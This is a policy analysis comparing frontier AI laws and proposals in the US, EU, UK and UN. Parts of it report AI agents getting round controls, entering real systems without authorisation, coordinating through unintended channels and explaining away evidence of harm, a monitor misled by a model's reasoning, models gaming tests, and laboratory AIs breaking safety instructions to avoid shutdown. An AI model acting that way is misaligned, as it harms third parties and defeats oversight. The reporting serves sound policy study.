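Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have 72 hours to report an incident once it had facts supporting a "reasonable belief" that one had occurred. If lives were in imminent danger, it would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. A company that monitors its models badly might never form a reasonable belief, so the rule depends on the framework being sound.

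Large developers would also have to send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from in-house use, normally every three months. California already requires similar summaries.

In Britain, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, after the Hugging Face incident. In her letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

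### Whistleblowers and liability

Employees often know about a problem before any outside verifier does. California bars frontier developers from retaliating against staff who work on catastrophic risk if they report a serious danger, and those staff can sue if the company does so. An engineer on another team who noticed the danger would have to rely on general employment law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

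The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section, although the Great American AI Act had one, according to DLA Piper. Employees could report an incident to the Under Secretary through the confidential channel open to the public, but the bill does not forbid employers from firing them for doing so.

None of the American texts does much for people harmed by a model. Penalties under the FRONTIER Act go to the government, and the bill creates no new right to sue a developer. But it leaves general state laws in place, which should include most negligence law.

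A revised EU directive, due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. A person injured by defective software will be able to claim from its maker without proving negligence, but will still have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the injury. This could be hard when a model gives different answers to the same question.

### Halting a model

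The European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model on the EU market, and can fine one that refuses. California and New York have given no official an emergency power to halt a model.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of several kinds of conduct, including giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and evading the control of the developer or user.

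The bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending" and applies the word to the risk, not the disaster. The Secretary could therefore argue that a model able to help a terrorist today presents an imminent risk, even if nobody knows of a terrorist using it. A court might read the word more strictly.

Anthropic's draft bill has similar numbers but a different procedure. The company confirmed that it was circulating the draft after Politico obtained a copy. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) says the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of the same scale from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) points out that a federal judge, not an agency, would decide.

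Suppose an evaluator discovers that a model can guide a novice through growing a dangerous pathogen, and that its safeguards are easy to remove.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that judged the risk imminent would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order based on a preliminary view of the evidence. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step if there was no time. The order would take effect as soon as the company received it.

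The company would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. To keep the model switched off for longer, the Secretary would need to issue a final order with written findings, which would last 90 days and be renewable. The company could not challenge the order in court until then, except on constitutional grounds, and the judge could overturn it only if it was unlawful or arbitrary. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

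Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator would also have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. But the government would then have to convince the judge, and the company could argue that no harm was imminent because nobody was growing anything yet. Unless the judge ordered a temporary halt, the model would presumably stay in use while the case was being decided.

The strongest argument for Anthropic's procedure is that the Secretary of Commerce is a politician who, under the FRONTIER Act, could issue an order, appoint the hearing officer and decide the outcome before a judge examined the evidence. A mistaken 45-day halt would cost a company that earned $50 billion a year from one model about $6 billion. Still, it seems better to halt the model before settling the dispute, because a company can recover from those lost sales, while the harm to a pandemic's victims would be irreversible.

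Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. The FRONTIER Act has a milder version of the same fault. Under it, only the Secretary could order restrictions on a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so if the Secretary chose not to act, no other federal official, including the president, could restrict the model on that ground.

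### Which models the two texts cover

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ |
| Who evaluates | Verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department |
| Who can halt a model | Secretary of Commerce, with court review later | A federal judge |
| State laws | Overridden on transparency, audits and incident reporting | Some overridden; wording under revision |
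| Status | Introduced on 23 July 2026 and referred to two House committees | Not introduced |

Anthropic's draft is stricter in one respect, because it sets a lower compute threshold. Based on the company's December disclosure, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would fall outside the FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier model, so the Secretary could not halt any of them under the Act, however dangerous they were.

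Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, which would make it hard to correct a threshold that was too high. When setting the thresholds, the Under Secretary would have to consider advances in algorithms, which are the main reason to think a threshold should be lowered.

Licensing is a stricter check than registration. Under the FRONTIER Act, an applicant for a licence would have to submit its methods for approval and show that it was independent of the AI industry. Anthropic's draft only requires evaluators to register, according to Bot Mutiny. Both texts would let the companies pay for outside checks, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The FRONTIER Act states that rule for auditors and leaves most of the rules on paying verifiers to the Under Secretary.

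### State laws and the prospects in Congress

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers over transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California and New York laws. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the ban covers existing duties, but the bill forbids states to "enforce" such rules as well as adopt them, which suggests that its sponsors meant to displace current laws too. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive because they are not on the list. States could still protect children, regulate the businesses that use AI, and set rules for their own purchases.

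The override of state laws drew the most criticism of the bill's predecessor. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake" that would turn the current floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought its "sweeping" override made it harmful on balance. The FRONTIER Act answers part of this criticism by limiting its override to three subjects, but unlike the draft's three-year override, it has no expiry date.

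In June 2026, Anthropic urged Congress not to block state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risk (The American Bazaar, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*, 2026). Four months later, critics argued that Anthropic's own draft bill would override state laws in exchange for weak federal rules. The company replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

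The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, which is unusual for an AI bill and probably its greatest strength. As of early September, LegiScan listed no action after the bill's referral to committee. No member of Congress appears to have introduced Anthropic's draft.

### The Commons committee's ten gaps

British MPs have found that British law lacks nearly all of these duties. On 13 October 2026, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, and then from representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. Five weeks later it published *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), which identifies ten gaps in the law. Other governments have laws or bills that address most of them.

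| Gap in British law | Closest rule elsewhere |
|---|---|
| 1. No definition of the harms and risks that are acceptable | FRONTIER Act: 50 people or $1 billion |
| 2. No legal right of access to models | EU: the Commission's power to evaluate models |
| 3. No independent verification of safety claims | FRONTIER Act: licensed verifiers |
| 4. Weak controls on training, containment and internal use | FRONTIER Act: verification and emergency orders cover internal use |
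| 5. No evidence of safety before release | EU Code: a report on each model |
| 6. No compulsory incident reporting | EU, California and, from January, New York |
| 7. No power to restrict or halt a model | EU: withdrawal from the market; FRONTIER Act: emergency orders |
| 8. Weak safeguards for irreversible release | FRONTIER Act: a new public report when a developer releases weights |
| 9. Inadequate liability and redress | EU: product liability for software |
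| 10. Weak protection for whistleblowers | California and the EU |

The order makes sense because the other gaps are hard to fill before the first. A tester with access to a model needs to know what to look for, and a minister with the power to halt a model needs to know how much danger justifies halting it. Companies currently make these decisions in their own frameworks, but the committee argues that they belong to the government, accountable to Parliament.

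According to the committee, no single approach will be enough, and Britain may need five together:

- targeted laws against known risks
- a legal duty on developers to prevent harm
- a framework of digital rights, with remedies for people whose rights are infringed
- criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm
- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety

The committee wants the government to explain how existing, proposed and new laws would work together. This would be useful because the five approaches could easily overlap. If someone used a chatbot to defraud pensioners, that person might have committed a crime, the developer might have broken its duty to prevent harm, and the pensioners might have a claim under the rights framework. Without clear rules on who pays, each company would try to make another pay.

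The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, had found the same problem two months earlier. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026), calls the current law "patchy and confused" and complains that large developers can pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems. Those businesses are often weaker and less able to spot the risks. The committee started from everyday harms such as deepfake sexual images, biased profiling of prisoners, and software that flags workers for discipline without good reason.

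The human rights committee's 20 recommendations include a duty of due diligence on developers and a ban on AI that infers people's emotions (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). The committee also wants a new oversight body that covers the whole supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). These proposals do not depend on whether a model is at the frontier.

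### The British government's position

Ministers have so far preferred expertise to legislation. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a government witness told a committee that "static forms of regulation" may not suit where the technology is going, and pointed instead to the AI Security Institute and the AI Growth Lab, a scheme for trying out AI products under adapted rules. The government's regulation for growth bill seems to follow the same approach. Judging by its title, it is mainly meant to reduce the burden of regulation on business and is not a frontier safety law.

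Narayan argued at the Labour Party conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He therefore saw no need to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, asked John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, about this claim, and he thought the minister was overstating it. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the copyright owners but is unlikely to be committing a crime. Copyright law also doesn't stop companies from training models abroad and selling them in Britain, which is how nearly all frontier models reach the country.

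On 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote more cautiously to the business committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

Prime Minister Andy Burnham went further on 30 November, when he told a committee of MPs that humans must remain in control of AI and set out four principles: control at every level, transparency, independent verification, and AI for good. Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham had just received a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that, on the current course, AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. He wanted developers to report incidents rapidly and suggested that independent experts might work inside the AI companies.

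Byrne was pleased to note that three of the four principles match gaps the committee had identified. But Burnham presented them as the start of an international conversation before Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies, and he did not announce a bill. In his next question, Byrne said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Principles may not be enough in such cases, because a principle of transparency gives officials no power to see the redacted material.

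Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in November 2023 and again in March 2025. It would create an AI Authority to coordinate the existing regulators and would require businesses that develop or use AI to appoint a responsible officer. The bill is closer to the human rights committee's approach than to the FRONTIER Act, because it covers AI in general and has no category for frontier models. It fell when the parliamentary session ended in 2026, as private members' bills do if they have not passed.

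### Defining harms instead of models

A law could make every developer responsible for preventing certain harms without defining which models are advanced. The business committee's proposed duty to prevent harm is a step towards this approach. Such a law would not need a compute threshold, a ranking of models or a theory of intelligence, and it would not go out of date when training became cheaper. It would cover a small model that designs toxins but not a large one that only translates novels.

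The usual objection is that such duties are too vague for a developer to know whether it has done enough until harm occurs and a court decides, and by then people may be dead. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for MPs, notes that people also disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

British workplace law suggests that the objection is too strong. Since 1974, employers have had a general duty to protect people from harm "so far as is reasonably practicable". That phrase is imprecise, but regulators made it workable by publishing codes and guidance for particular trades. Inspectors can also order an activity to stop as soon as they believe it risks serious injury, without waiting for an accident.

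The comparison has limits. Inspectors know how an unguarded saw injures a hand because it has happened to thousands of people. Nobody has comparable experience of a model that helps to start a pandemic, so the first codes of practice for AI would rest on tests and forecasts, which companies would dispute.

A drafter can reduce the vagueness by putting numbers on the harm, as the FRONTIER Act does, but this leaves some harms out. The Act counts only damage from a single incident, so a model that independently ran a thousand separate frauds of $2 million each would cause $2 billion of losses and might never meet the definition. The Act also would not cover the everyday harms that worried the human rights committee, such as deepfake images and biased profiling, because however many people they hurt, they do not involve a weapon, a cyberattack, a model that commits a serious crime on its own,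 or one that evades control.

Definitions based on harms and definitions based on classes of models suit different duties. Registration, safety plans and testing have to begin before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous, so a law needs a simple way to decide who must do them, such as a threshold for compute or spending. By the time an official wants to halt a model, there should be evidence about that model, and its training compute no longer matters. Congress could improve the FRONTIER Act considerably by keeping the 10²⁶ threshold for paperwork and letting the Secretary issue emergency orders against any model that meets the definition of catastrophic risk.

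## Systems the definitions miss: internal models, open weights and agents

Two OpenAI models carried out the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, and CSIS noted that one was unreleased. A law that applies only once a model is released would not have covered it. Definitions of advanced AI also tend to miss open-weight models several months behind the leaders, and agents that get much of their ability from the tools and time people give them.

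### Models used only inside the company

A definition that takes effect on release works only if developers release their best models, and staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to stop doing so. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They described unreleased models that are far more powerful than anything the two companies sell and that have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. Some think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

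An OpenAI spokesperson replied that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility starts in training, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security.

The sources are anonymous, and outsiders can't test the models. But some of the models' work is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years.

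A release-based definition fails mainly because it takes effect only when a model is released. Before then, the regulator responsible for deciding which models qualify may not know the model exists, and so can't assess it.

Unreleased models also complicate the summit definition, which compares a model with "today's most advanced models". If those include unreleased models, the best public model might not count as frontier AI. A drafter could avoid this by comparing every model, released or not, with the best public model.

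Some insiders would keep the most capable models in-house and give outsiders access through products for business, science and mathematics. This would make it less clear whether a model had been released. A customer who uses the model through a product arguably has access to it, but a company that sells a drug designed by its private model has released only the drug.

Current laws cover internal use unevenly. The EU AI Act's duties depend on a model reaching the EU market. Under recital 97, they do not apply to a model that its developer uses only for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A company could argue that this exempts a model that only helps to design its successor.

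California requires developers to publish a report on a model only when they release it. However, a large developer's safety framework must cover the risks of internal use, and the duty to report serious incidents also applies before release. New York's duty to report incidents, which starts in January, also does not appear to depend on release. Britain has no equivalent law, and neither does the United States at the federal level, although the FRONTIER Act would cover internal use.

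There is now good evidence that internal use of AI models can harm outsiders. On 28 July, a model that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing took actions nobody had authorised. The institute concluded that capable agents in internal research settings can cause harm, as can people who misuse public models, Dunton reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*.

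OpenAI has already treated internal use and release as separate decisions, with a separate standard for internal use. The Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter that OpenAI paused internal deployments of Astra that did not meet new security requirements while still planning to release the model. A law could also separate the two decisions.

### Models that anyone can download

Nobody can recall a model's weights after publication, and safeguards built in beforehand may not last. A developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people with the weights can often reverse this easily, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

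A regulator therefore has to act before publication, and may have very little time. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. British and American government testers examined the model together around that time. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) judged it significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the most recent leading models. If the result had been alarming, neither government could have ordered a Chinese company to keep its weights private. Britain is usually in this position, because most of the leading developers, open and closed, have their headquarters in the United States or China, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee.

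The test can also fail if it covers only models that match the leaders. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag between open and closed models by finding the first public closed model to reach each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

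Kimi had been only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By this method, a model falls another day behind every day, even if no competitor releases anything. A law covering models less than 90 days behind would have applied to Kimi at first but stopped applying on 30 November, although anyone could still download the same file.

The lag also varies by ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI, put the best open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cybersecurity. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. AISI's cyber tests in July found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

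The measured lag of open models also depends on the test questions. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, put the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, possibly because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not. A statute that relied on the lag would need to name the test, and the figure would still leave out any internal models that were further ahead.

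A model half a year behind can still be dangerous. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3 could carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, but Epoch AI's independent work also supports concern about the model. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reported that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each.

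A standard that rises with the best available models would exclude GLM-5.3, but a hospital's defences against attacks using GLM-5.3 do not improve when OpenAI releases a better model. A fixed test for specific dangerous abilities would keep GLM-5.3 covered.

The lag is more useful as a warning to defenders. When a closed model first shows a dangerous ability, defenders have some months to prepare before an open-weight model has it too. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi performed about as well on three simulated networks as a closed Anthropic model from June, so in this case defenders had about five months before the weights were public.

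### What openness is good for

Forbidding developers to publish powerful models' weights would be the simplest way to close the gap, but it would sacrifice benefits. AISI points out that users can run open-weight models without sending their data to the developer, and adapt them to particular tasks. The developer can't later change or withdraw a model that users depend on. Researchers need access to weights for some kinds of safety work, including some of AISI's own.

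Open-weight models are also cheap, which helps attackers as much as small security teams. At the developers' advertised prices, one of AISI's long cyber tests cost about $85 with two Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) makes the case for openness more warmly, as expected from an organisation that campaigns for it. It gives the example of a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market. In another example, farmers in East Africa use a model on their phones to diagnose cassava disease without a signal.

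These are good examples of what people gain from owning a model, but they are weak evidence against a narrow rule. A model small enough to run on a phone and recognise cassava disease is nowhere near the frontier, so a rule that tests for dangerous abilities would not restrict it. The harder cases are a hospital that wants a highly capable model for confidential records, or a defender who wants one to find flaws in a private network, because they might lose access to a model they would have used well.

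A law that exempts open models has to define "open". The EU AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. To qualify, developers must publish the weights and architecture, but they don't have to publish the training data. The usual definition of open source also requires information about training data, which Mozilla found in none of the 16 notable open releases it examined. Many more models could qualify under the Act's definition than under the usual one.

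### Agents and the limits of testing a model

On 7 September 2026, the British AI minister told Parliament about the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had reported over the summer. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) describes the same pattern each time. People set a task, then left an agent to work for hours or days and decide for itself how to do it. Agents got round technical controls and reached real systems they were not supposed to access. In one case, hundreds of them coordinated over several days through channels nobody had intended them to have. Some also tried to get outside people to act for them.

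Narayan stressed that all of this happened in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced. He thought existing security practices and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. He also said that every affected organisation had met its country's cyber security standards, so meeting those standards had not been enough.

That month, Anthropic published a more detailed assessment of four incidents of its own, all in cybersecurity exercises it runs before releasing a model. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and the models entered real companies' systems. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

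One of the four models was an internal research model, and another was an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found no sign that any model had tried to hide its actions or had pursued a goal beyond the exercise. It still judged their behaviour misaligned, because they were reckless in pursuing the task and explained away evidence that the systems were real.

The incidents show that a single test can establish little. The research model stopped its attack once it recognised that the target was real, but when Anthropic restarted it from various points in the same exercise, it usually carried on attacking. In a simulated version of the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed a problem this serious.

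A definition based on the model alone can cover the wrong thing and apply the wrong test. Marking a model's answers to questions reveals little about what it would do with 34 hours, hacking tools and a network. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk", and that assessments should cover the full system, including its tools and autonomy. Booz Allen has an interest in this conclusion because it sells cyber defence services, but the incidents support its argument.

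A fuller test can also make a model look less dangerous. On short cyber tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it did only as well as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. A regulator who tested only short tasks would therefore have overrated it. The model may have been worse at long tasks in general, or it may have got stuck on one difficult step.

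Testing a single instance of a model can also miss what many copies can do together. A hundred instances can divide up a job, share what they find and keep trying after most of them have failed. Each of Anthropic's incidents involved a single instance, so the evidence about coordination comes from other sources, including Narayan's description of a case with hundreds of agents. That evidence is enough to justify testing groups, but it gives little indication of how much ability each extra copy adds.

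It is also unclear whom a law should bind. An outside partner built all four exercises in which Anthropic's models went wrong. AISI's incident also involved Claude Mythos 5, but the institute ran that test itself and had deliberately switched on internet access. A law that bound only frontier developers would apply to Anthropic but not to the partner or the institute, even though they set up the environments.

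Partners must now meet Anthropic's requirements before running its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. The British government is considering whether a forthcoming statutory code or other security guidance should address autonomous AI in more detail. Such provisions could apply to whoever operates an agent, without requiring a definition of frontier AI.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in Congress after the Hugging Face attack, focuses on running systems. According to the Center for AI Safety, it would require "covered developers" to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down a covered AI system. A developer can do this with agents on its own servers, but not with a copy that someone else has downloaded and runs on their own computer. If the bill covered open-weight developers and made no exception for downloaded copies,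 it could in effect forbid them to publish weights.

### Three repairs and what they cost

Legislators could make duties start earlier, attach them to companies instead of models, or require action after an incident. Each approach covers some of the systems the definitions miss.

| Repair | Internal models | Open-weight models | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties that start at training or first internal use | Covered | Covered before publication, if the developer is within reach of the law | Covered if the test includes tools |
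| Duties on developers | Covered | Original developer covered, but not people who modify the model | Developer's own agents covered, but not other companies' |
| Duties after an incident | Covered if somebody notices | Covered if the duty also binds whoever runs the model | Covered if the duty also binds whoever runs the agent |

Starting assessment earlier is the most direct way to cover internal models, but it burdens work that may never lead to a product. Developers make many unfinished versions of a model, and fully assessing each one would be slow. Exempting them would still be a mistake, because an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 caused one of Anthropic's four incidents.

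A compromise would require an assessment before a model first receives tools that let it act on other computers. The trigger should not depend on whether the model has an internet connection, since the instructions in all four of Anthropic's exercises wrongly stated that it had none. Regulators would also become a target for spies, because they would have to hold secret information about unreleased models.

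The main advantage of **rules on developers** is that a company can't escape them by keeping a model in-house or describing it as a prototype. They also suit duties that concern the whole company, such as protecting weights from theft. However, they create paperwork for a large company's harmless products, and those that depend on revenue or spending can miss small companies, as California's revenue test does.

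**Duties after an incident** don't depend on predicting which models are dangerous, and they could apply to testers and customers as well as developers. But somebody has to notice the incident first. Anthropic's fourth incident took place in January, and the company found it only in August, after an initial search of about 141,000 records had missed it. A rule requiring a report within 72 hours of discovery would not have required one during those seven months.

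Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. One of the automatic monitors Anthropic tested would have missed the most serious incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the target as simulated.

A law that punishes late reporting but doesn't require companies to search for incidents gives them a reason not to look. The law would therefore also have to require them to keep records and check them regularly, which costs money and means storing a lot of sensitive material. For the worst harms, such as an engineered pandemic, learning from the first incident would be far too late.

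None of these fixes can recover weights that a foreign developer has already published. A government can still punish people who misuse them within its borders, but otherwise it has to rely on better defences.

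## Proposals for international agreement

Because AI models can spread beyond the reach of any one country's laws, campaigners, UN experts, companies and governments have proposed international rules. The proposals range from a treaty on AGI to an incident hotline between Washington and Beijing.

The proposals differ in who would run them, which terms they need to define and how anyone would check compliance. In general, proposals that require more of states need more precise definitions.

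### A UN convention and the 2025 expert panel

The Montevideo summit called for a UN convention on AI in September 2023. A convention is a treaty, so governments would have to negotiate it. Parliamentarians can press governments to start talks and can vote on the result, but they can't open the talks themselves. In *AGI Governance and the United Nations*, Glenn describes the summit as 70 parliamentary delegations and the IPU agreeing to cooperate on AGI regulations. This overstates what was agreed, because the summit only asked parliaments, in its outcome document, to consider such regulations. The summit's definition would also have been a poor basis for a treaty. It described machines that nobody had built, so a convention that used it might have left states with nothing to control.

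In May 2025, the panel of AGI experts that Glenn chaired for the former General Assembly presidents developed the idea into five proposals, each requiring a different amount of agreement.

**A special session of the General Assembly** would require the least agreement in advance. Under the UN Charter, the Secretary-General calls one at the request of the Security Council or of a majority of members, which now means 97 countries. Delegates could meet without a definition of AGI and debate one at the session. In 2025, the Millennium Project announced that the Assembly's president had received the report and that discussions on carrying it out were under way. A year later, Glenn still listed a request for the session among the points for discussion.

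**A global observatory** would track research relevant to AGI and warn member states early of security problems. It is the most practical item on the list because it could publish several measures of progress without choosing a single threshold. The OECD said in June 2025 that it would create indicators of progress towards AGI, so some of the work has begun. Data would be hard to get, however. Public test results do not cover the unreleased models that worry staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, and the observatory could not make the companies hand over their internal results.

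**A certification system** would confirm that an AGI was under control, did not deceive people, had values aligned with human values and came from a secure developer. However, an AI may behave differently when it is being tested. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warns that leading systems are getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results. Until testers can deal with this, a certificate would not show that an AI was honest outside the test.

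**A framework convention** would set shared objectives first and leave the details to later protocols. Governments protected the ozone layer this way. The Vienna Convention of 1985 stated general aims, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 set limits on named chemicals. The parties can tighten these limits by a special majority vote that binds all of them without new ratification. An AI protocol could let its parties adjust a compute threshold in the same way, which would be a good way to keep it up to date. However, nobody can identify AGI as reliably as a chemist can identify a banned gas.

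The panel asked only for a feasibility study of a UN agency. It conceded that managing AGI would be far more complex than the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. In May 2026, Glenn suggested that a "Committee of the Willing" could carry out the study without waiting for all 193 UN members to agree.

Glenn hoped to have an international agency and national licensing systems within three years. UN negotiations tend to be slower. In November 2026, governments agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons after 13 years of discussion, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). They left open whether the rules would be binding.

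### Model licensing laws through the IPU

Glenn's other suggestion in May 2026 was for the IPU to form a committee with AGI experts to write generic legislation, without going through the treaty process. Parliaments could adapt this legislation to set up national licensing systems for developing and using AGI.

Model laws have worked in other fields. The UN's trade law commission published one on commercial arbitration in 1985, and more than 80 countries have since based legislation on it. A model law on AI could also help legislatures that lack specialist staff. The IPU reported that members of parliament at a series of events in Geneva in July 2026 said many legislatures, especially in developing countries, need better technical advice to keep up with AI. The Commonwealth Parliamentary Association's *Geneva AI Week reinforces the essential role of Parliaments* (2026) adds that many lack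 the expertise to assess the risks.

A licensing law needs a more precise definition than an observatory does, because companies have to know whether to apply. If the IPU's committee used the Montevideo wording, no company could tell whether it needed a licence. If the committee used one of the later definitions, such as AI that matches people at "diverse" cognitive tasks, some products already on sale might need one. The committee could instead list particular abilities, as recent national bills do, but it would then be licensing dangerous AI rather than AGI.

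The same law would also have different effects in different countries. A licensing system in Uruguay could control who uses a model there, but only the United States, China and a few other countries could use one to control how companies train frontier models. A developer could move its training to a country that had not passed the law. Arbitration laws spread because businesses prefer to work in countries that have them, but some businesses would prefer countries without AI licensing.

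### What the UN already has

The General Assembly created the scientific panel in 2025. It has 40 members from 37 countries. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also served on Glenn's AGI panel, and the journalist Maria Ressa. The members took office in February 2026 and wrote their preliminary report in about a month and a half, according to a United Nations transcript of the launch on 1 July. A comprehensive report will follow in 2027.

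The preliminary report hardly mentions AGI. The introduction lists it as one of several things people have meant by "AI", and no heading refers to it. The report mainly covers general-purpose AI, which it defines as AI that can perform, or adapt to, a wide variety of tasks. It uses "frontier", in quotation marks, for the most capable models.

Loss of control gets more attention. The executive summary warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It adds that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that AI systems in laboratories have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The summary does not describe what might happen if people lost control of AI outside the laboratory.

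In slides from May, two months before the report came out, Glenn attributes to Bengio the explanation that there is "unfortunately no AGI working group" on the panel, although one group looks at misalignment. By this account, most members were much more worried about current harms, inequality and the concentration of power. Some, including ordinary academics as well as members with ties to industry, resisted anything they considered hypothetical, so the report would mention deception by AI but not the loss of control that could plausibly follow.

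This account is second-hand, and Glenn has an interest in it because he wants the panel to set up an AGI group. But most of it fits what the panel published. The United Nations (2026) press release lists seven subject areas, from economics to child safety, and AGI is not among them. The prediction about loss of control was too pessimistic, since the report briefly discusses the control problem.

Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation to be included. The report barely covers AGI, but that may reflect only what 40 people could agree on in six weeks, so it is weak evidence that the members think AGI is unlikely. At the launch, Bengio described AI that designs better AI as a plausible scenario for which the world is not ready.

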